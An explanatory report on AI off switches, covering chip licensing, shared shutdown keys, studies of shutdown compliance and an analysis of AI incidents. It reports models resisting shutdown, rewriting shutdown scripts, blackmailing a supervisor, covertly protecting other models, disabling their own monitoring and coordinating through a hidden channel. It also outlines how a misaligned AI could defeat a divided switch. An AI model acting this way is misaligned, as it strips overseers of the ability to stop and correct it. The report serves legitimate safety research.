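Chip makers object that a built-in off switch would make everyone less secure. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls such switches "a gift to hackers" and points out that its processors run medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. It compares a chip that has a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Its main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the NSA introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for the government. Researchers soon found flaws that outsiders could exploit.

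The comparison is only partly fair. The Clipper Chip gave the government access to private messages, whereas a license controls whether a chip runs and need not reveal what the chip is doing. CNAS would also limit licenses mainly to data-center chips, which excludes many of the machines on NVIDIA's list. A later CNAS primer (2024) cites Apple's Secure Enclave, which protects iPhones and MacBooks, as a built-in control that puts the customer's security first.

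NVIDIA is right, though, that a switch creates a single point of failure. Petrie's thousands of blocks make it hard to run a chip without a license, but they all accept any license signed with the right key. A thief with the key could authorize any chip, and someone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable them all. Keeping more copies protects against destruction but makes theft easier. To guard against theft, Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign each license together and using different keys for different batches of chips.

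Hoefer (2025) raises a similar objection to location tracking in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, arguing that attackers could exploit the tracking features, smugglers could fool or disable them, and honest companies would bear most of the costs. Nvidia and other companies had also called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Yet by Eastland's account, Nvidia announced at the end of November 2026 that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own processor-tracking software. This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it doesn't address Hoefer's point about smugglers.

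Dividing the keys among countries might make chip licensing more acceptable to foreign buyers. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* describes how China's internet regulator demanded documents about a remote kill switch it believed was in Nvidia's H20 chips, which the company made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that any such switch existed. If suspicion alone could cause this dispute, few governments are likely to willingly depend on chips that need a license from Washington.

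### How many holders should have to agree

The number of keys needed to stop a system affects both how often a necessary stop fails and how often a wrongful one happens. Suppose five parties each hold a key, and each calls for a stop with probability 0.9 in a real emergency and 0.05 when nothing is wrong. These figures are illustrative, and the table assumes that the holders decide independently.

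| Holders who must agree | Chance that a needed stop succeeds | Chance of a wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.999% | 23% |
| Two | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| Three | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| Four | 92% | 0.003% |
| All five | 59% | 0.00003% |

In an example with five holders, each independently has a 90% chance of responding when a stop is needed and a 5% chance of wrongly trying to stop the system. If any one holder can stop it, a needed stop fails only when all five fail to respond, a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But the probability of a wrongful stop is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, because one holder's mistake is enough. Requiring all five makes wrongful stops extremely rare, but the chance that all of them respond in an emergency is only 0.9⁵, or 59%. With these numbers, requiring three is a good compromise.

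Extending a halt could require more holders than starting one. Any one holder could halt the system for a few hours, but it would take three to extend the halt. Wrongful stops would still be common, but short. Perez's emergency orders would limit mistakes in a similar way, because they expire unless the agency justifies them again.

Most of the benefit of requiring three of the five holders to agree depends on their independence. If all five rely on the same report and always reach the same conclusion, they amount to a single holder. A needed stop then succeeds 90% of the time and a wrongful one happens 5% of the time, however many holders must agree. Even a 1% chance that a false report convinces all five would raise the risk of a wrongful stop under the three-holder rule from 0.1% to 1.1%. A 5% chance that a network failure cuts off all five would lower the success rate of a needed stop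 from 99.1% to 94%.

Key holders for an AI system could easily all depend on the same evidence, because most information about a model comes from its developer. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer must report a serious incident to the provider before it tells the authorities. Perez would give regulators a second source of evidence by having the deployer tell both at once. He would also require the authorities to respond to credible evidence with a reasoned decision by a deadline. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with an employee's access and the right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this, but only voluntarily.

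The arithmetic changes again if the holders vote on whether to renew a license, because a holder who doesn't respond then counts in favor of stopping. This helps in an emergency, when some holders may be asleep or cut off, but at other times it can stop a safe system. Suppose that three of the five must sign each renewal, that each is unavailable 10% of the time, and that an available holder wrongly refuses 5% of the time. Each then signs with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and fewer than three sign about 2.4% of the time. With daily renewals, a safe system would lose its license about nine times a year. Giving the holders several days to sign would prevent most of these lapses but would also let a dangerous system run for longer.

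When five parties share the switch, requiring all of them to agree to a shutdown lets any one of them keep the system running. If the system instead stops unless all five sign for it to continue, any one of them can shut it down by refusing to sign.

### An international off switch

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch" for the most advanced AI as a whole, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless its development changes course. If governments used the switch, the resulting moratorium, which Barnett and Scher call a "Halt", could last for decades. They favor an eventual Halt, but argue that even people who oppose one should want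 the ability to stop.

That more modest aim has support inside the industry. Perez reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". But the statement concerns the speed of development and does not settle who could halt a system already in use.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, set out how governments could enforce a pause. Their "Compute Pause Button" would prevent anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. It has three parts:

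- controls in the hardware, such as licenses or a cap on the number of operations
- registers that track chips from the factory to the user
- export controls and limits on how many chips companies may produce

Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of this technology, especially the hardware controls, is not ready, and they do not assume that the political will exists. They chose computation as the trigger because regulators can measure it before a model exists, whereas tests for dangerous abilities can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. They cite proposals to set the limit for a training run at 10²⁵ operations and to scrutinize clusters of chips that can perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the limit in about 28 hours. A license lasting several days would therefore expire too late to enforce the limit, unless it also limited the number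 of operations, as Petrie's does.

Any fixed limit would also become less effective as developers learned to do more with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a model trained at the limit would be as capable as one that would have needed eight times as much computation when the limit was set. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the limit regularly. But a limit on training would not stop models that already exist. To stop those, governments would need control over the chips that run them.

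Countries would also need a way to check that others were complying. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a separate processor on each AI chip that could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and what it would be able to do. A government might accept this more readily than foreign inspectors in its data centers, provided it trusted whoever made the processor.

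Barnett and Scher leave the chain of command open, including which institution would be in charge and when it should press the switch. The shared-key example suggests why this is difficult. If five countries hold keys and one of them owns the dangerous system, that country may refuse to stop it whatever the evidence. If it does, a rule requiring all five to agree would fail. If only three had to agree, the other four countries would still provide enough votes 95% of the time, but only 73% of the time if an ally of the owner also refused. Letting any one country order a stop would solve this problem, but it would also let each country halt its rivals' AI whenever it liked.

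How well a divided switch resists hackers and a misaligned AI depends on what happens when the holders are silent. If three of five holders must vote to stop the AI, it could keep running by cutting off three of them. If three must instead renew a license for the AI to run, cutting off three would shut it down, so it would have to steal their keys or deceive them into signing. But a hostile government could then shut down every licensed chip by blocking communication with three holders until the licenses ran out.

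## Do present AI agents stop when told, and by whom?

Someone who wants to stop an agent will often message it first, because a message is quicker than a government order and doesn't interrupt anyone else's work. Researchers have sent agents tens of thousands of these requests. Present agents usually stop, but how often they do depends on the model, the wording of the request and whether the agent has finished its work. Several of the models that stop most often also stop for people who have no right to stop them.

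### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish tested thirteen leading models for shutdown resistance in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026). Thorstad regards their experiment as the most comprehensive assessment of such resistance. Each model had a list of math problems to request and solve one at a time. Partway through, a notice warned the model that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

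When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Telling Grok 4 to shut down even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown ahead of every other instruction.

These rates do not show whether the models wanted to survive or only to finish the math. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tried to separate the two explanations in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They built a similar test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. Their standard was stricter, as they counted the model as complying only if it triggered its own shutdown at the next step.

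| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| A notice warns that the next request will cause a shutdown | 7% |
| The user has also told the model in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The user puts shutdown ahead of the task and explains how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the model has finished the task | 100% |

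If Gemini had a survival drive, the threat of replacement should have increased its resistance, and finishing the math should have made little difference. The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Gemini's written reasoning suggested confusion too. In a third of the runs in which it failed to comply with the bare notice, that reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle.

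Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the test is evidence of accidents caused by unclear instructions, but weak evidence that models pursue aims of their own. They do not claim that their wording would work everywhere. Even 1,000 compliant runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

In the discussion below the post, a critic replied that the models had still reasoned that they should avoid shutdown because it would interfere with a goal, and that users cannot explicitly ban every harmful shortcut. One author answered that a goal the user sets for a single session is much less dangerous than one the model has in every context, because the user can limit the session goal in plain language.

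Both are partly right. A model that resists shutdown to finish its math behaves like Omohundro's chess robot. But if one clear sentence can make the model stop, its operator has a simple remedy that would not work on an agent with a fixed goal of its own.

### Whether the result holds for other models and tasks

Thorstad gives four reasons not to conclude from such experiments that future models would resist when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe:

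- Nothing serious was at stake in the math test.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- The problem lay largely with Grok 4, which already had a reputation for unusually high safety risks.
- Clearer instructions removed the resistance, and so did telling models the reason for the shutdown.

An older result fits less well with the idea that models resist only to finish their work. In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 4 fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Most of the models they tested still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would have had the same priorities. The researchers suspected a mixture of causes, including a wish to survive, bad reasoning about the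 company's interests and distrust of the set-up.

Two tests from late 2026 weaken Thorstad's points about a single study and a single model. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports on work by Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests when it received only a warning, but in 2% when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. In a separate task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although it was instructed not to interfere. An agent may therefore stop another agent's program without permission, as well as resist its own shutdown.

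The larger DeepSeek V4 Pro also resisted shutdown. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model disabled its shutdown script in 40% of relevant runs without guardrails and in 12% with DeepSeek's guardrails. The tests come from Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but Concordia designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no veto over the findings. The public summary omits the number of cases and the wording of the instructions, so it is hard to tell whether unclear instructions caused this behavior.

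Both groups found that the models often seemed to detect that they were being tested. Concordia saw signs of this in 80% of its runs without guardrails. This might make a model behave better than usual, or it might lead the model to treat the shutdown as a puzzle, as Gemini did. The rates could therefore be lower or higher than in ordinary use.

Models may also resist the shutdown of other models. tportal's *AI agenti nisu neutralni* describes a study in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models simple jobs, such as deleting files from a server, that would shut down another model. All seven often protected the other model, although nobody had asked them to. A wish to finish the job cannot explain this, because protecting the other model meant leaving the job undone. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly and called the shutdown unethical or harmful, while the others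 more often acted covertly. The finding matters to companies such as OpenAI, which relies on one AI model to order that another be halted.

Thorstad's point about stakes still holds, since none of these tests involved a possible catastrophe. Fangcun's test also supports his point about clear instructions, which cut resistance from 39% to 2% but did not eliminate it.

### 63,000 stop requests

Schlatter, Fangcun and Concordia all gave models a chance to interfere with a shutdown mechanism. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, asked whether agents stop when a message tells them to. Thornley is one of the co-authors. Their method turns a recording of an agent at work into a test:

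1. The researchers take a recording of an agent's messages and the results its tools returned.
2. They cut the recording off at some point and insert a stop request.
3. They give this history to a model as its own work so far.
4. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the request's signature and then decide.

Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified consists of faults to repair in real software, Terminal-Bench 2 of jobs that an agent does by typing commands, and SWE-chat of recorded sessions in which developers worked with an agent. For each task they tried six requests at ten points in the recording, which makes 7 × 150 × 6 × 10 = 63,000 tests. The six requests were:

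- a plain instruction to stop now
- an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer
- a production failure that required the agent's computing resources
- a scheduled shutdown
- the cancellation of the task
- a warning that the agent had used 95% of its budget for generating text

Every shutdown request included a line describing it as a signed order from the operator and explaining how to check the signature. Biyani and colleagues counted an agent as non-compliant if it postponed the shutdown, refused it or tried to keep working. Overall, agents were non-compliant in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat, but the rates varied widely between models.

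| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

These rates exclude replies that registered no decision, such as empty or garbled ones. The overall rates were 3.2%, 9.7% and 3.3% when counting every agent that failed to stop, which is what an operator in an emergency would care about.

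Even a very low rate of noncompliance matters when an operator runs many agents at once. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-Sol had a 0.33% chance of not complying with a stop request. If each of the roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July 2026 test had the same chance, about four would have carried on after being told to stop.

The wording of the request also affected compliance. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 27% of the requests that cited a production failure, but only 2% of those that cancelled the task. Compliance was highest for cancellations in all three collections. This fits Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation, since a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish, and supports Thorstad's view that a clear reason helps.

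Biyani and colleagues checked whether their tests looked artificial by having two other AI models judge how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The average rating was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 the same judges gave transcripts of real use. The SWE-chat results may therefore be the best guide to ordinary work, although the models under test might have detected signs of a test that the judges missed.

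The method has other limits. The researchers blocked any further commands, so the tests did not show whether an agent that agreed to stop would stay stopped. All the tasks involved software, and the agents pursued only goals that a user had given them. An agent that talked its operator out of sending a stop request would count as fully compliant. DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse in Concordia's test than in any of these, perhaps partly because obeying a message to stop is different from leaving a shutdown mechanism alone.

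### Why agents carried on

Agents often explained why they had not stopped, and Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort the explanations. On Terminal-Bench, agents called the request suspicious in 39% of non-compliant replies and put the task first in 22%. On SWE-chat, they put the task first in 26% and called the request suspicious in 21%. On SWE-bench, they gave no reason in 52% and claimed the work was nearly finished in 14%. An agent's explanation may not be its real motive, but these explanations show little sign of a wish to survive.

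Models could also become more inclined to finish as the work went on. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% for requests near the start of the recording to 1.2% for those near the end, and for DeepSeek it rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. But on Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 22% to 3%, mainly because it was less likely to treat later requests as suspicious.

Agents that doubted a request could have its signature checked, but Qwen, which wrote most of the replies expressing suspicion on Terminal-Bench, rarely did. In roughly 300 of the 63,000 tests, a check showed the agent that the request was genuine, but the agent still did not stop. These cases made up 61% of the non-compliance on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. In one case, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a repair it had finished.

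Some of the non-compliance was confusion rather than defiance. In 18.5% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat, the agent accepted the order but gave the command to postpone instead of the command to stop. This mistake could still leave a runaway agent running.

Most agents that failed to comply on the two benchmarks issued the next command for their task without announcing that they would not stop. Only 17% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench formally postponed or refused the shutdown, so a monitor that checked only for refusals would miss most of the non-compliance.

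### Agents that stop for anyone

Biyani and colleagues first sent the same six requests as plain text, without the signature check and without telling the agent whom to trust. Non-compliance was higher without the check for every model and benchmark except Grok on SWE-bench, where it was zero either way, and DeepSeek on Terminal-Bench. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 47.5% without the check to 11.7% with it, and Fable 5's fell from 23% to zero.

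These comparisons exaggerate the effect, because replies that registered no decision counted as non-compliance only in the runs without the check. The table below shows the share of replies that did not register a stop, both with and without the check. Most models still registered a stop more often with the check. DeepSeek did so much less often, perhaps because it had trouble with the more complicated reply format.

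Biyani and colleagues also hid the overseer's order in data that the agent read during its work, such as spreadsheets and code. In these tests, stopping was a mistake because it meant anyone able to edit a file could halt the agent. They planted 32 such orders for each model, again without a signature check.

| Model (Terminal-Bench 2) | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without it | Did not stop for the overseer's order, without it | Halted for a planted copy of that order |
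|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 4% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1% | 7% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 4% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | 29% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 7% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6% | 23% | 4% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26% | 48% | 18% | 0 of 32 |

Gemini, Grok and GPT-5.6-Sol rarely ignored a real request to stop, but they were also the easiest to stop with a false one. Fable and Qwen almost never obeyed a false request, but ignored many real ones. Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents with no way to check where a request comes from reduce one of these failures by increasing the other.

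Their own figures suggest that the trade-off is less strict than this. All the planted requests used the overseer's wording, which agents obeyed more readily than any other. Kimi and DeepSeek always stopped when they received that order in the ordinary way, but each stopped for only 5 of the 32 planted copies. Fable stopped for 48 of 50 ordinary requests and 1 of 32 planted copies. These models could apparently tell a message addressed to them from text in a file. That ability is useful, but an attacker may get around it by finding a way to put a false order where real ones appear. With only 32 trials per model, even Qwen's perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of about 9%.

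Obeying an unauthorized stop order can do damage. If the AI agents that defended Hugging Face in July had obeyed any stop order they found in a file, the intruders could have switched off the defense by planting one.

### What a signature proves

The check in ShutdownMod uses a private key for signing and a public key for verifying, as Petrie's licensed chips do. A controller, a program outside the agent's reach, manages the exchange:

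1. The agent's instructions identify the trusted operator by a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the public key.
2. When the operator orders a stop, the controller uses the private key to sign the exact text of the request, together with the task's identifier and the time.
3. If the agent asks for a check, the controller verifies that the signature matches the key, the task and the request.
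4. The controller returns its verdict with the fingerprint, which the agent can compare with the one in its instructions.

A forger cannot reuse an old signature, because it will not match a different task or an altered message.

The signature check protects an agent only if the agent uses it. GPT-5.6-Sol verified 7% of the Terminal-Bench requests and stopped for nearly all of them. Kimi verified 27% and stopped for 94%. These models apparently accepted the words "signed operator directive" without checking the signature, and a forger could write the same words. Biyani and colleagues did not combine planted orders with the signature check, so it is unknown whether the check would have prevented Gemini's 26 mistakes. It would be safer for the controller to check every request automatically before the agent reads it.

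A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key approved the request, not that this person had the right to order a stop, had good reason to, or obtained the key honestly. Whoever writes the agent's instructions chooses which key the agent accepts, and so decides who has the authority to stop it in practice. If Cursor had put only its own key's fingerprint into the agent at PocketOS, a stop request from PocketOS would have failed the check. A government with a lawful order would need its own key or a company willing to sign for it. Signatures could protect companies from forged orders under the AI Kill Switch Act, but they would not show whether a genuine order was justified.

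An agent also needs a rule for unsigned stop requests. If ignoring a genuine request would do 50 times as much harm as halting by mistake, halting is better whenever the chance that the request is genuine exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. For most work, then, an agent should stop first and let a person restart it if the request turns out to be false. The answer changes when the interruption is itself dangerous, or when attackers learn of the rule and send so many false requests that hardly any are genuine.

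### Stopping an agent without asking it

There is much less evidence from real work. According to IT之家, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an internal model working as a research assistant had read in a staff chat that a system update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. Instead it saved notes for a handover, warned the researchers and asked for a missing access key, which it then used to move itself to the new system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not consider this behavior misaligned, but said that a model that prepares for its own shutdown could make other incidents more serious. Nobody had told the model to stop, so it is unclear from this episode whether it would have obeyed.

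Perez argues that operators should not depend on a model's cooperation. A model weighs even a firmly worded instruction against everything else it has read. But it can act only through the ordinary software that runs it, and an operator can revoke that software's credentials, close its account or cut its connection, whatever the model writes in reply. OpenAI's central service stops research jobs in this way.

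Imposing a halt may cut off work that an obedient agent could have completed or reversed. It also works only if somebody notices that a halt is needed. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring meant to catch their misconduct.

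## What has stopped harmful AI systems in practice

In most recorded cases of harm from AI, nobody stopped the system while the harm was happening. Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses kept by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. He wanted to know what had stopped each system and, where nothing had, whether people lacked the ability or the authority to stop it.

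### What 1,213 incidents show

Perez used the database as it stood in May 2026. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified 1,400 incidents under rules he had fixed beforehand. They worked from the same reports, without access to each other's answers. Where they disagreed, he decided the case himself or applied tie-breaking rules he had registered in advance. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

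The AI system was not stopped in 972 of the 1,213 cases (80%). In the other 241, companies withdrew the system 76 times, government agencies ordered a stop 58 times, courts did so 41 times, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off 34 times. A technical stop built into the system, which most people think of as a "kill switch", was used in only 32 cases.

Many of these stops came after serious harm and could only prevent it from happening again. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after flight-control software contributed to two crashes. Perez counts both as stops, although his rules exclude a withdrawal that follows a completed harm. He recorded no stop when a Silicon Valley mall docked its security robots in 2016, within days of one running into a small child. That case is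 hard to distinguish from Uber's, so the 80% figure depends partly on where he drew the line.

### Missing authority, missing technology and unused stops

Perez judged that a stop was possible in principle in all 972 cases. In 340, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In 506, no one had the authority to order or require a stop, and in the remaining 126, the technology to stop the system was missing.

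His example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American courts kept using it for bail and sentencing decisions despite well-documented errors and racial bias, because no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it. A fatal 2016 crash illustrates missing technology. A Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and no system then existed that would have recognized the danger and braked in time.

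The results look different for what Perez calls agentic systems, which include self-driving cars and patrol robots as well as software agents. The table is calculated from his counts and percentages.

| Outcome | Not agentic | Assists a human decision | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 155 | 48 | 38 |
| Stop available but unused | 190 | 103 | 47 |
| Authority missing | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| Technology missing | 71 | 25 | 30 |
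| All incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |

In cases where no stop was available for an agentic system, the technology to stop it was missing in 30 and the authority in only 5. A law that only authorized officials to stop such systems would therefore have done little in most of these cases. This is one reason Perez wants to require each firm to keep a working means of stopping its own part of the system.

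In 47 of the 82 agentic incidents that were not stopped, a stop was available but nobody used it. New technology or new authority might not have changed the outcome in those cases. In September 2026, OpenAI staff similarly had the evidence and the means to stop a run but let it continue for more than two hours.

Agentic systems were still stopped more often, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for non-agentic systems. The difference remained after Perez allowed for the type of harm. He does not know whether this is because people are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous.

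### How much the figures can bear

The database contains only reported incidents. If an engineer quietly halts a faulty system before it hurts anyone, the case will probably never appear in it, so the true share of failures that people stop could be much higher than 20%. The May 2026 version also predates the attack on Hugging Face.

The two models' answers about what had stopped the system matched in 80% of incidents, but their answers about whether a stop had been feasible matched in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases in which the models had agreed and changed the answer in five. The overall share of incidents with no stop seems fairly solid, since it was 83% among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically, but the reasons for the missing stops are less certain.

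Under Perez's rule, deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms count as lacking authority, because victims mainly need a legal duty to remove the material. But he also recorded that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance, which is a technical gap. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Counting those 249 as technical gaps would reduce the share lacking authority from 80% to 41%. The finding that agentic systems mostly lack the technology does not depend on the rule, which can only move cases toward lacking authority.

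That finding has a different weakness. It relies mostly on cases involving vehicles and robots, and a failure such as a car not recognizing a trailer has little in common with a coding agent deleting a database. Of the 30 agentic cases without the necessary technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and 6 involved software agents.

Perez found only two cases of a system resisting a stop. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting political claims about South Africa into unrelated answers, despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither closely resembles an agent that disables its off switch to protect a goal. The data include so few software agents that the rarity of such cases is weak evidence of what more capable agents would do.

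### Six places to halt an agent

A language model acts only through a separate program, which often runs on a different company's servers. Shutting down either the program or the model can therefore leave the other running, and halting the system at only one of Perez's six places does not stop everything.

Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a group of clinics. It has ordered 5,000 syringes of the wrong size, emailed the clinics telling them to throw out their old stock, and scheduled a payment for midnight. It is about to order needles when a manager notices the mistake.

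| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt does | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The company that provides the model | The agent gets no new instructions | The needle order, if the program has already received it |
| Access to tools | The deployer | The agent can't use the supplier's ordering system | The program may retry or find another supplier |
| The program's server | The deployer or a cloud company | The program stops | Someone may restart it elsewhere |
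| The model's servers | The company that provides the model | The model stops answering requests | The program, along with any action it has begun |
| The chips | The chip maker or a regulator | The model has nothing to run on | The program, if it runs on other machines |
| The power supply | A utility or data center | All the equipment at that site stops | Anything running at another site |

The chips are mostly a theoretical option for now, because export controls decide who may acquire them and not whether they keep running.

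None of the six halts cancels the syringe order, recalls the emails or stops the midnight payment, so the manager has to contact the supplier, the clinics and the bank. The bank and the clinics should come first, because the payment goes out at midnight and incinerated syringes can't be recovered.

Some designs automate this work. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a rollback in which the software returns the agent to an earlier state and performs a compensating action, such as cancelling an order, for each completed step. This requires a full record of what the agent did and a way to reverse each action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found that the ability to undo outside effects such as payments and deletions was the rarest form of rollback.

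Even pressing "stop" in the agent's own program may leave work running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) says that for a complete stop, the program should start no new tools, send the model no new requests, withdraw any open request for a person's approval, and stop the helpers it has launched. It also warns that if someone kills a run at the wrong moment during startup, the command it launched can keep going, though an operator who sees the agent's window close could easily assume that everything has ended.

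### When other agents have acted on the error

An agent's mistake may also survive in the work of other agents. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, tested this in a smart home. A planning agent gave a faulty schedule to an assistant that answered questions and controlled a lamp. A separate agent operated two other devices and never read the schedule. By the time of a late alert, 7 wrong lamp commands had typically gone through and 13 more were still to come. The researchers then compared several ways to intervene:

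- Blocking the planner's output prevented none of the 13, because the assistant had already read the schedule.
- Stopping the planner's whole team prevented all 13, but also shut down the assistant.
- Blocking every device command prevented all 13, but also blocked 10 correct commands from the separate agent.

The researchers' own system, Airlock, records what each agent has read and stops only the work the error has reached. It blocked all 13 wrong commands and let the 10 correct ones through. But in this test it did no better than stopping the team. The error was already in the assistant's memory, so the assistant could give no correct answers whether Airlock paused it or let it continue.

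Airlock was more useful in larger workflows where much of the work was still sound. It saved 68 to 96 percentage points more of that work than existing methods that also let no harm through. But it depends on receiving the agents' records in time. With 63 agents, the records arrived up to about a minute late, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided further harm after the alert.

Zhan and colleagues also examined the stop controls in widely used software for building agents. Several can cancel a task but may let an action already in progress finish, and none tracks which agents have used a faulty output.

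OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in July. Its agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they had turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the store, but within two days newly started agents had built another board, and many of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Perez notes that the channel between agents is another place to intervene, in addition to his six, and that none of the laws he surveyed covers it.

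The target of an agent's actions can sometimes cut the agent off too. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) recounts that OpenAI traced the attack and asked for its credentials to be revoked, then learned that they already had been. Revoking them closed one route into Hugging Face but left the agents free to try elsewhere.

### When stopping does harm

Operators of chemical plants have long faced the danger of stopping too abruptly. A plant may hold material under high pressure or in the middle of a reaction. Simply cutting the power can let the reaction run out of control and release the toxic gas that the shutdown was meant to contain. As Perez explains, engineers therefore plan the order of a shutdown and define a safe state for the plant to reach. Sensors trigger the shutdown valves when a reading crosses a threshold, and relief valves and physical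 containment provide further protection. In a common design, a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards the safe state.

The plant also needs someone with the authority to start a shutdown. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The person who first notices a danger often isn't trained to shut down the unit safely.

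An AI agent needs its own definition of a safe state, which will depend on its task. For the clinic agent, it might mean that no payment is pending, the supplier has put the order on hold, and every clinic knows to keep its old syringes. An agent halfway through moving patient records might need to finish copying a file, or restore the original, before it stops. The EU AI Act requires a safe state but does not define it. Perez points out that whether an agent has reached one depends on which of the six places somebody halted and what they preserved at each step.

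Waiting for a safe state also gives a dangerous agent more time. An agent attacking another company's servers should lose its connection at once, even if this leaves its own files in disorder. For ordinary faults, an orderly stop is usually better. Operators need to decide in advance which kind of stop to use for each danger, because they may have only seconds to act.

#### Services that depend on the system

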